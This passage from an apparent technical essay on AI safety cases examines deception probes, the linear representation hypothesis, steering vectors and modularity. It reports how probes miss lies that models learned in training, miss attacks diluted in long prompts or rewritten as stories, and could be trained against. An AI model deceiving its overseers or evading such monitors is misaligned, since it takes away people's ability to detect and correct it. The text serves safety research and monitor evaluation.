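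In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others, and checked how many the autoencoders recovered. Three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. The features they recovered were almost all among the most frequent, so these autoencoders may miss signs of rare and dangerous behaviour.

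*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to *B* randomised versions of the network and count the number *k* that score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is *(1 + k)/(1 + B)*, which is roughly the chance of a result this good if the method detected nothing that the network had learned. Even if no randomised version scores as well, researchers need at least 19 of them to get the p-value down to 5%. For a probe, researchers can also train a copy of it on arbitrary labels. If the copy does nearly as well, the probe is flexible enough to learn almost any labels, and its success is weak evidence about the network.

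If a probe beats a random baseline, the network has learned something relevant, but the probe may be detecting the tone of the deceptive training examples rather than deception itself. To check this, researchers need test inputs unlike the training set. Splitting one collection of examples at random is not enough, because both halves share the same topics and phrasing. Holding out whole kinds of situation is better, as in Goldowsky-Dill's example of the car salesman and the backdoored code. It also helps to fit a nonlinear probe to the same activations. If it catches deceptive reports that the linear probe misses, the activations contain the information in a form that the assumption does not allow for.

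If a safety case depends on the claim that the model uses a supposed deception direction, the test must include an intervention on that direction. Researchers should compare the effect of changing it with the effect of changing a random direction by the same amount, since any large enough disturbance can alter what a model does. They should also check that the output changes in the predicted way. If the assistant becomes honest about failed checks, that supports the claim, but if it stops reporting on checks altogether, the intervention may have damaged something else.

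A test of a deception probe also needs cases in which the model really deceives, most of which will have to come from model organisms. A separate team should make these, because the team that built the probe would probably train the organisms to deceive in the ways it had in mind when it designed the probe, and the test would confirm its own idea of what deception looks like. A separate team can choose different training methods and different lies. It should also include some models not trained to deceive, without revealing which, so that the first team cannot succeed by raising the alarm every time.

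Both teams need to agree on the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they could too easily decide afterwards that a missed case was not deception, which would repeat the problem with "some features are linear". Redefining the feature after a failure can be reasonable, but it creates a new claim that needs a new test.

### How many trials

The threshold in the entry comes from a short calculation. If the probe misses a fraction *p* of deceptive reports, the chance that it misses none in *n* independent trials is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

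*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The upper limit on the miss rate is 4.9% for 60 trials and 1.0% for 300. A developer who wants to bound the rate at 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials. The true rate may be far lower than these limits.

A good probe can also fail a small test. A probe that misses only 1% of deceptive reports has a 45% chance of missing at least one in 60. The developer could allow one miss, but would then need 93 trials to support the same 5% bound. The developer must not try many probes on the same trials and report only the best. A probe with a true miss rate of 5% gets through 60 trials without a miss about one time in 22. If a team tries 20 such probes with independent results, there is about a 61% chance that at least one will have no misses.

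The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 60 deceptive reports come from three model organisms, 20 from each. If the probe tends to catch either all of an organism's lies or none of them, the developer has in effect run only three trials. Three successes out of three are compatible with a probe that fails on as many as 63% of such organisms. To learn how often the probe fails on a new kind of deceptive model, the developer needs more organisms, because extra transcripts from the same three will hardly help.

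These bounds apply only to cases like those in the test. Suppose that a fifth of the assistant's deception in deployment takes a form that the test did not include, and that the probe misses all of it. After 60 clean trials, the overall miss rate could still be 24%, since the probe might also miss 5% of the other four-fifths. After 300 clean trials it could still be about 21%, and more trials of the same kind would never bring it below 20%. The developer doesn't know whether the untested share is a fifth, none or nearly all, and can't work it out from this calculation. Passing the test on an ordinary model also doesn't show that the probe would work on a model that someone has trained, deliberately or by accident, against the test.

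### How cryptographers treat unproven assumptions

Cryptographers have long relied on assumptions they cannot prove, such as that nobody can quickly find the prime factors of a very large number. Security proofs in cryptography are usually conditional. Naor writes in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) that such a proof shows that either the system is secure or the assumption is false.

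Naor states these assumptions in the form that, for problems of size *n*, no attacker who computes for at most time *t* succeeds with probability greater than *ε*. A structural assumption in a safety case rarely includes a time limit like *t*. For example, the entry for the coding assistant could state that a team with access to the activations has two weeks to make the assistant write a deceptive report that the probe misses.

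Naor also warns against circular arguments. In his example, Alice designs a signature scheme and proves it secure under a new assumption, and Bob wonders whether that assumption is any weaker than the statement "this signature scheme is secure". A safety argument about a probe can be circular in the same way. If a developer assumes that the assistant's deception always lies along the direction the probe reads, and concludes that the probe will detect deception, the developer has assumed nearly everything it wanted to prove.

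His remedy is for whoever relies on an assumption to publish a challenge, a problem that an attacker could solve if the assumption were false. He grades assumptions by how much work it takes to set such a problem and check a solution. The assumption that factoring is hard does well because anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Some assumptions allow no such challenge because they claim that for every attack, something exists that defeats it. If nobody can find it for a given attack, a defender can reply that it exists but is hard to find.

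An assumption of completeness can be impossible to refute if it doesn't specify the features. Someone who claims that every harmful plan activates some feature in the network can answer any apparent counterexample by appealing to a feature that researchers have not discovered yet. The claim that every harmful plan activates at least one of 400 specified features can be tested, because a single harmful plan that activates none of them would refute it.

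The comparison with cryptography has limits. Factoring is the same problem for everyone and doesn't change over time, whereas each new model needs a new set of structural assumptions. Outsiders also can't attack an assumption about a model's activations if the developer keeps those activations private. Finally, anyone can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors, but people may disagree about whether a report was deceptive.

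### What two years of scrutiny were worth

A precisely stated assumption that experts have attacked and failed to break can still be false. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers submitted it in June 2023 to a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) listed it among the last nine candidates in May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation. In the discussion that followed, one participant quoted a NIST report that described HAWK's security assumptions as "relatively novel".

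HAWK's security depended on lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in more than a thousand dimensions. The scheme disguises a simple grid, and an attacker who could work out how the disguised grid matches the simple one would have the secret key. In 2024, researchers broke one assumption behind the scheme by using a symmetry of the lattice that the designers had not allowed for, and the designers amended the assumption to exclude that symmetry. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then proved, in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, that an attacker who knew a further symmetry of a certain kind could halve the number of bits of security. They did not find a way to obtain such a symmetry, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

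Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found such a symmetry. The model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, under a researcher who was not an expert in lattices. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that the resulting attack reduces the work of recovering a key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations for the smaller of the two proposed versions, and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the larger. By these estimates, the number of bits fell by 28% and 37%, although Anthropic described the attack as cutting the key strength in half. Both versions are still impractical to break. On HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers had supplied as a challenge, the attack recovered a key in a few hours on one server.

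The two years without a successful attack on HAWK were evidence of its security, but weaker evidence than they seemed. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks "came very close". Van Gent believed in hindsight that only one modest step had been missing, and another person reached similar results later the same week. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. HAWK had survived partly because few people had spent long enough on it. A reviewer should therefore ask how much effort the attackers put in, how skilled they were and how close they came, as well as how long the assumption has survived.

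Stating the assumption precisely helped once it failed. Van Gent and Pulles could say a year in advance what kind of discovery would weaken HAWK and by how much. After the discovery, Straznickas and Weis could say that it did not carry over to Falcon, a related scheme. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic's announcement, explaining on the Hawk website that simple repairs such as doubling the parameters would make it uncompetitive. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users were at risk.

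It also helped that the result was easy to check, since the attack either recovers the key or does not. On the same day, Anthropic published a faster theoretical attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Nobody can run that attack in practice, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A developer who invites attacks on a deception probe should decide in advance what counts as a success, for instance a report that contradicts the assistant's own log and raises no alarm. The developer can also have its strongest model look for attacks, as Anthropic did with HAWK. If nobody has tried as hard to break a structural assumption, it deserves less trust than HAWK did in June 2026.

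## The assumption that concepts are linear directions

A deception probe works only if a weighted sum of the model's activations can detect deception on the inputs the model will receive. This requires more than the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that some features are directions, but it doesn't require every feature to be one. Even the strong version, that every feature is a direction, would not guarantee that the probe works, because a network can store a feature as a direction that no weighted sum can detect reliably.

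### Storing a feature and reading it out

A layer of a language model typically has a few thousand dimensions, but the text it processes can involve far more concepts. If every concept needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a layer with 4,000 dimensions could represent only 4,000 concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of these. Concepts represented this way interfere with each other, but any one piece of text involves only a few of them, so the interference usually stays small.

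Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish between storing features linearly and reading them out linearly. Storage is linear if the activation *h* is a sum

*h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …*

where *z₁* is the strength of the first feature in the text and *a₁* is its direction. Readout is linear if each feature has a probe vector *b* that recovers its strength to within a small error. For the first feature, the probe computes

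*b·h = z₁(b·a₁) + z₂(b·a₂) + z₃(b·a₃) + …*

The first term is the signal, and all the others are interference. Suppose 100 other features are active at strength 1, and each overlaps with the probe vector by 0.01. If the overlaps have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the error is about 0.1. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 1, which is as large as the signal. Ordinary text would rarely produce this worst case, but an attacker who can choose the text could search for it.

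Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a layer needs to hold *m* features if at most *k* are active at once. By a classical result, about *k* log(*m/k*) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor, if any method of readout is allowed. For linear readout, they proved that about *k²* log *m* are enough and that at least about (*k²*/log *k*) log(*m/k*) are necessary. All of these grow only with the logarithm of *m*, so a layer can hold far more features than it has dimensions, even with linear readout. However, doubling the number of features active at once roughly doubles the dimensions needed for non-linear readout and roughly quadruples them for linear readout.

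A network could therefore store all its features as directions and still pack them too tightly for linear probes to read accurately. Adding a threshold, as a monitor does to decide whether to raise an alarm, hardly helps, because the lower bound also holds for binary classifiers. But the theorem is about reading every feature in every possible combination. A developer may care about only one feature, and the network might give that feature a direction with unusually little interference from the others.

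The direction that stores a feature can also differ from the one that best detects it. In an example from the paper, the directions for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, so a probe along the "cat" direction would also react to happy texts, but a probe perpendicular to the "happy" direction detects "cat" perfectly. So a developer who has found a good probe for deception can't assume that pushing activations along the probe's direction is the best way to make the model honest.

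### The evidence for directions

Linear probes on the Othello network classify discs far more accurately as "mine" and "yours" than as black and white, probably because the players take turns. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. The network may store whose disc it is and whose turn it is as directions, but no weighted sum of the two gives the colour, because the colour that "mine" refers to changes with the turn. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the network stored the board non-linearly.

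A deception probe could fail for the same reason. People chose the label "deceptive", and the network may classify situations differently, for instance by what the listener already believes. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is represented non-linearly, because researchers may not have found the feature the network uses.

Lee and colleagues cite both probes and interventions as evidence that several features relevant to safety are linear directions. Researchers found directions for the sentiment of film reviews in three small language models. In four other models, they turned negative text positive by adding a direction to the activations. Another group found directions for truthfulness and honesty in LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A broader study covered refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, hallucination, persuasion and pessimism. In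 a model with 28 layers, both probing and steering worked best at layer 15. Anthropic's researchers found directions in Claude 3 Sonnet associated with deception, sycophancy and security vulnerabilities. They also made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge by amplifying another direction.

The agreement between probes and interventions is good evidence that these models use the directions, at least on the texts the researchers tried. It's less clear that two studies of "truthfulness" are about the same feature. Lee and colleagues give the example of gender, which meant turning "king" into "queen" in one study and biased assumptions about nurses in another. Similarly, a direction that responds to stories about deception may not be the one that matters when the model itself deceives someone. Results can also differ between similar relations within one model. In LLaMA 2 7B, researchers found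 a linear representation of the relation between a country and its capital but not of the relation between a part and its whole.

### Circles, shells and spirals

The best-known counterexamples are the days of the week and the months of the year. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one dimension and don't split into simpler ones. They found days and months arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday, so the circles aren't just an artefact of how researchers plotted the activations.

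A linear probe for Monday or for the weekend could work well even if a model represents the days of the week as a circle, because a straight cut can separate any one day or run of neighbouring days from the rest. It can't separate Monday and Thursday from the rest, because any cut with both days on one side also includes all the days between them, going one way round the circle or the other. Steering is harder because moving every day forward by one means rotating the circle. Adding a single vector can't do that, since the shift from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the shift from Thursday to Friday.

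Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a more thorough departure from linearity in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time. As Lee and colleagues describe it, these networks recorded a token's position in concentric layers, so positions differed in the size of the activation, not its direction. No flat boundary can separate an inner layer from an outer one, but a probe that measured the activation's size could do so easily. The result shows that training doesn't always produce linear directions, though it is weaker evidence about transformers, which process text differently.

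Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 3 8B arrange numbers in spirals when they add two-digit numbers. A spiral combines a straight axis with a circle, so the same representation can be linear for some properties of a number and not for others. Suppose the spiral made one turn for every ten numbers. A linear probe could use the axis to detect whether a number was greater than 50, and the circle to detect whether it ended in 7. It could not separate odd numbers from even ones, because they alternate around the circle. A linear probe could find that distinction only if the network also represented it in some other way.

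The counterexamples all involve things with a natural order, such as dates, positions and numbers. Deception has no obvious cycle or sequence, which is some reason to hope that its representation is simpler. But researchers knew to look for weekdays arranged in a circle because they already knew that weekdays form a cycle. If a network represented deception as a curved shape, they might not know what to look for.

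### Whether linear features can produce a curve

Researchers still disagree about the weekday circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines it in Llama-3.1-8B, partly with 6,720 prompts that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If the model arranged the days in a ring, doubt between Monday and Thursday might move the activation along the arc, past Tuesday and Wednesday. If each day instead had its own direction, like a spoke, the activation should be a mixture of the Monday and Thursday directions.

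Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend linearity more generally in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features, each with its own direction, and that curves appear because the strengths of these features vary together. Suppose a network has twelve features, one for each month. The March feature might be strong in the middle of March and weaken towards the end, as the April feature grows. If we plot each day's twelve strengths as a single point, the points for the whole year trace a closed loop, even though each feature lies along a straight line.

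To test this, Peng and colleagues gave 366 dates to a Google embedding model, which turns each text into a single list of numbers. They took twelve month-related features from a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 directions and kept only the strengths of these features. The dates still formed a curve, and so did 374 colours when they repeated the test with eight colour features. Because they had discarded the directions, the arrangement of the directions could not have produced the curves.

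This shows that a curve in the activations doesn't by itself refute the linear representation hypothesis, but not that linear features explain the known counterexamples. Peng and colleagues looked through the features and chose ones that seemed relevant, and they reported curves only for dates and colours. They tested only embedding models, and they name the intermediate activations of language models as a natural next step. They also didn't examine how a model uses the curve. Engels and colleagues had evidence that two language models calculate with the circles in their activations, and a list of twelve separate months leaves out the order that the calculation depends on.

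The theory also risks becoming too flexible. Enough short overlapping pieces, each with its own direction, can approximate almost any smooth curve, so rebuilding a circle this way is weak evidence. The theory's other predictions are better tests. If atomic features exist, autoencoders of different sizes should find many of the same ones. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 directions had a match in every larger one they trained, up to 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the main directions of variation in data. Many researchers had expected much less overlap.

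Even if the theory is correct, it gives limited assurance about rare features. Its main theorem guarantees that an autoencoder finds a feature only if that feature occurs more often, by some constant factor, than all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary combined. An intention to sabotage would occur far less often than that, so the autoencoder might never learn its direction, even if the intention had one.

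### Frequent and rare concepts

Rarity may also affect whether a network forms a linear representation in the first place. Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied this with facts that link two things, such as France and Paris. They took the activation for the subject at an intermediate layer, *h(France)*, and asked whether a fixed map could turn it into the final-layer activation for the object:

*h(Paris) ≈ W·h(France) + b*

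The same *W* and *b* have to work for every country and its capital. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-J and OLMo 7B that such maps tend to exist for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data. The maps tend to fail when the subjects and objects rarely occur together, as with a company and its chief executive.

An earlier study found the same contrast between capitals and chief executives, even though the models had learned both kinds of fact well. A model can therefore use information well without storing it linearly. So even if a developer shows that a model is competent in a dangerous subject, a linear probe may not be able to detect when the model is using that knowledge.

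Dangerous concepts are rare in training data, so they may be less likely to be linear than the concepts researchers usually study. This is a conjecture, because Merullo and colleagues studied factual relations between two things rather than single properties of a text. A map from companies to their chief executives has to produce a different person for each company, whereas a deception probe only has to give one number. The researchers also found a correlation between frequency and linearity, so frequency may not be the cause.

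Deception may not be rare, since novels, news reports and court records are full of it. A particular combination may be rare, such as an AI system hiding sabotage from the company that runs it. If a network builds this combination out of common parts, like concealment and computer code, probes for the parts may still work. But the network might instead learn the combination as a separate concept late in training, and results about common facts would then be little help in predicting what form the concept would take.

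A developer could test the conjecture with harmless concepts, some common in the training data and some rare. It would confirm that the model handles them equally well, then measure how accurately linear probes detect each one in new text. If the probes were less accurate for rarer concepts, probes for rare dangers would need stronger evidence than probes for sentiment or refusal. Until someone runs this test, a dangerous feature's rarity is a good reason to ask for direct evidence about it, but isn't evidence that the probe will fail.

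### How reliably steering works

A steering vector is the simplest intervention based on linear representation. Researchers collect pairs of answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and record the activations for each. The steering vector *s* is the average difference between the two. To produce more of the behaviour, they add a multiple of it to the model's activations:

*h′ = h + λs*

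*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 pairs to make each vector and 500 multiple-choice questions to test it. The vectors were made with seven styles of prompt, and for every style they moved the model's answers in the intended direction on average. But 29–43% of individual answers, depending on the style, moved the opposite way. For single behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

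The vectors worked best where the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Where the directions were scattered, the differences largely cancelled in the average. A typical individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, conclude that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. Developers can check for this with little effort by measuring how closely the individual differences agree before they rely on the vector.

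Different styles of prompt also produced very different vectors for the same behaviour. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. This was partly because some styles recorded the activation at the answer and others just before it. But the vectors worked about equally well on average, so it is hard to regard any one of them as the model's direction for that behaviour.

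Even for behaviours that were hard to steer, Braun found that linear classifiers separated the two kinds of activation with little or no overlap. This doesn't show that a probe can read a behaviour that a steering vector can't control, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations that he had used to train the classifiers. Activations in this model have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large, a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, however one labels them. Only tests on new examples could show whether the classifiers had found a real difference.

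Braun's test questions came from the same datasets as the training pairs. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) also changed the prompts in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. Many vectors still worked, but for several concepts, reasonable changes in wording made them fail. Success depended mostly on the dataset and much less on the model, which suggests that the failures are not just a result of Llama 2's age, though newer models may still be easier to steer.

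These results matter for tests like the one in which Anthropic inhibited directions associated with awareness of being tested. Anthropic reported how often the model misbehaved overall, but this average can stay almost the same if the intervention works on some inputs and has the reverse effect on others. A safety case that relies on steering should therefore report both the average effect and the share of inputs on which the effect was reversed.

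### How probes fare on new inputs

Google DeepMind has used probes in its commercial Gemini service to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks. This is easier than detecting deception, because the evidence is in the user's prompt and experts can label it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), the research behind the system, trained most of its probes on short prompts and tested them on several other kinds, including very long ones.

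| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, but the second row suggests that linearity was not the main problem. Both probes give each token a linear score, but the first averages the scores, while the second looks for the highest score in any short stretch. The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding a request with computer code, up to about a million tokens in all. A harmful request of 500 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes one part in 1,800 to the average. The second probe avoids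 this dilution but has more chances to raise a false alarm, and it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about computer security.

The attention probes are non-linear and learn which tokens to give weight to. The ordinary version did almost as badly on long attacks as the simple linear probe, so making the probe more flexible was not enough. Training on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore selected the design in the last row, which they trained only on short prompts. But when another Gemini model rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them.

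Lie detection is closer to what a safety case about a scheming model would need. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that their linear probe, often called the Apollo probe, caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in the code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected the error, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

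Cooney and colleagues then compared lies that a model is instructed to tell with lies that it learned to tell in training. For the first kind, they told 31 models to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. For the second, they trained 13 model organisms to keep secrets. One type, for example, believed that the user was a woman and chose French word endings accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers checked the organisms' written reasoning to confirm that the models held the beliefs they denied.

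The researchers scored the probes by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Random guessing scores 0.5. The Apollo probe's median score fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones. The median for a new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Probes generally scored higher on instructed lies in more capable models, but the researchers did not test whether this also holds for trained lies.

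The drop has more than one cause. Part of it comes from the threshold, which was chosen on ordinary text and was in the wrong place. Ignoring the threshold, the Apollo probe still gives a lie a higher score than an honest answer about 75% of the time, down from 91%, so its scores still contain some information. The kind of lie also mattered. When Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models the gender secret as an instruction, the Apollo probe was again close to guessing, so training can't be the whole explanation. The new probe did well on the instructed version, at 0.85, so its later decline is more likely to be an effect of training.

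Earlier tests of lie detectors are hard to interpret because the models tested may not have been lying. On a benchmark called Liars' Bench, existing detectors had also performed near chance in many settings. But Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of older model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words automatically, and in either case there is no lie to detect. Their own 13 organisms are also limited, because all of them came from two closely related models and learned to lie by imitating a model instructed to lie, which may not be how dishonesty would arise in practice.

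A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes evidence that deception probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play. Such a probe may be detecting made-up content in general. It would do well on a test in which every lie involves made-up content and every honest answer is factual, but it might miss a model that misleads people by leaving out one important fact.

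None of these failures shows that networks store deception non-linearly. Cooney and colleagues also considered small non-linear networks as probes. The cause may be the examples, the threshold or the definition of the feature, and a better linear probe might overcome all three. That possibility doesn't help a developer whose safety case relies on an existing probe. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may be useful as one of several tools in an audit.

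## The assumption that functions sit in separable parts

A developer who can't reliably detect when a model uses a dangerous ability may prefer to remove it. That plan depends on the ability being separable from the model's other functions. Programmers write software in separate parts so they can change one without disturbing the others, but standard training rewards a language model for predicting text whether or not its functions are separate.

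### Three meanings of modularity

Researchers use the word "modular" for at least three properties. Separate activity means different neurons (here, individual numbers that a layer computes) are active for different tasks. Selective removal means removing a part harms one task but not the others. Clean replacement means engineers can replace a part with one that works differently, and the rest of the network still works as before.

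Separate activity is the easiest kind of separation to observe, but it is the weakest evidence that a function sits in a separable part. A coffee machine's light is on whenever the machine is brewing, but the machine would make coffee without it. Similarly, some neurons may be active whenever a model discusses viruses without storing any of its knowledge about them. Even if a part can be removed without damaging other functions, it may not be cleanly replaceable, because later layers may depend on the exact form of its output and fail when a substitute's output differs.

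Removing dangerous knowledge has to be selective. Under the modularity formula given earlier, performance on the dangerous skill must fall to about that of a model that never learned it.

Disabling a harmful tendency usually requires replacing it with a better one without damaging the model's other abilities. Suppose a coding assistant tends to hide failed checks. Engineers can't just remove whatever produces the false reports, because the assistant will still encounter failed checks and has to respond to them somehow. They need it to report the failures honestly and write code as well as before.

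A developer might also hope to inspect only the part of the network that does the planning, which would be far less work than inspecting all of it. Inspection doesn't alter the network, so the part can have other functions too, but all the planning has to happen there. Finding the neurons that are most active during planning doesn't establish this, because they may do only some of the planning.

### Modules that no single neuron reveals

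Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Suppose a network performs two tasks, one that depends on a signal *a* and another that depends on a signal *b*. One neuron carries *a + b* and another carries *a − b*. Both neurons are active in both tasks, and removing either one harms both. Yet half the sum of the two neurons' activities is *a*, and half their difference is *b*. The tasks are separate in these coordinates, and an engineer could remove *a* without changing *b*.

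In that example, rotating the axes is enough. If the neurons carry *a + b* and *b* instead, the directions for the two signals are 45 degrees apart, and no rotation can put them on perpendicular axes. A linear map that also stretches the space can do it, since subtracting the second neuron's value from the first's gives *a*.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, define modularity in three ways. A network has unit-level modularity if two functions use separate sets of neurons, orthogonal modularity if some rotation separates them, and linear modularity if some invertible linear map does. Each definition includes the one before, because reordering the neurons is a kind of rotation and a rotation is a kind of invertible linear map. To reduce distortion, the paper limits how unevenly the linear map can stretch the space.

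To find the parts, they multiply the activation *h* by a matrix *Q* and split the result into three blocks:

*Qh = (z₁, z₂, z₃)*

They train *Q* so that a simple readout can perform the first task from *z₁* alone and the second from *z₂* alone. Everything else goes into *z₃*. Then they set *z₁* to zero at every time step, convert back to the original coordinates and let the network continue. Afterwards they do the same with *z₂*. If each removal harms only its own task, the result is a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists treat as the best evidence that two functions are separate. Their index of dissociation is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended losses, or zero if that is negative. For example, if the removals lower accuracy by 50 and 40 percentage points on their own tasks and by 3 and 5 on each other's, the index is 0.40 −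 0.05 = 0.35.

They applied the test to recurrent networks with 256 units, each trained on 11 tasks from cognitive neuroscience. Two of the tasks, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, have nothing in common. In networks with the softplus activation function, choosing the right neurons was enough to reach an index of 0.59. In tanh networks, choosing neurons gave 0.00, a rotation gave 0.37 and a linear map gave 0.47. Earlier researchers had found no clear groups of specialised neurons in tanh networks, but this result shows that such networks can still have separable functions.

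A flexible enough map might make a network look modular when it isn't, so Saha and colleagues ran controls on ten networks trained for a different experiment, in which the network judges either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Their fitted maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with about 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. Results from the same networks also suggest that a good probe is weak evidence that the network depends on the direction it finds. A single direction explained 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion signal, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a block of 15 dimensions cut accuracy on motion by about 39% and accuracy on colour by less than 4%.

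The failures matter more for safety than the successes. When one task was to compare two stimuli and the other was to make the same comparison after a delay, the index never rose above 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. It was no higher when the second task was to make the comparison while ignoring a distraction. A change of coordinates cannot separate two functions that use the same computation, and dangerous abilities often share most of their steps with legitimate ones. For example, designing a vaccine and designing a pathogen both require knowing how a virus enters a cell.

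The abstract also mentions ablation (removing a part) in vision and language models, but Saha and colleagues removed subspaces only from the recurrent networks. In the larger models, they checked whether inputs that lay close together in one subspace shared the corresponding property. In the image model Swin-Base, for instance, an image's neighbours in the "style" subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the "content" subspace. When the method could only reorder neurons, the ratio was 1.1. They found a similar separation between grammar and meaning in small language models. These results show that the information is separable, but not that one could remove a language model's grasp of grammar without damaging its grasp of meaning.

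### Modules in large language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) removed parts of large models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which rely on different networks in the human brain. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To estimate how much each neuron mattered to a task, the researchers multiplied the difference in its activation between the two problems in a pair by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron.

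They then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and two from different domains shared 3.0%. In the removal test, they replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the other version of the problem and measured accuracy on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average if the two tasks were from the same domain and by 2.5% if they were not. GPT-2, a much weaker model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This makes it less likely that the tasks' vocabulary alone explains the pattern.

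This is good evidence of selective removal between broad domains at the level of single neurons. It doesn't contradict the finding that grammar and meaning separate only after a change of coordinates, because Han and colleagues put both in the language domain. But developers rarely want to remove a whole domain. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen is part of biology, and this experiment doesn't show whether anything so narrow could be removed without damaging the knowledge around it. The removals also weakened abilities without eliminating them. Accuracy on tasks related to social reasoning fell by only 7.9%, which leaves the model far better than one that never learned the skill.

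Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked only at neurons' activity. They recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, responded to a varied set of prompts. An algorithm then sorted the neurons and prompts into 5 to 20 groups, so that each group's neurons were highly active on its prompts. The groups made sense to a human reader, with topics like programming, mathematics and writing. With 15 or 20 groups, a simple classifier given only each group's activity could identify a prompt's category about 82% of the time.

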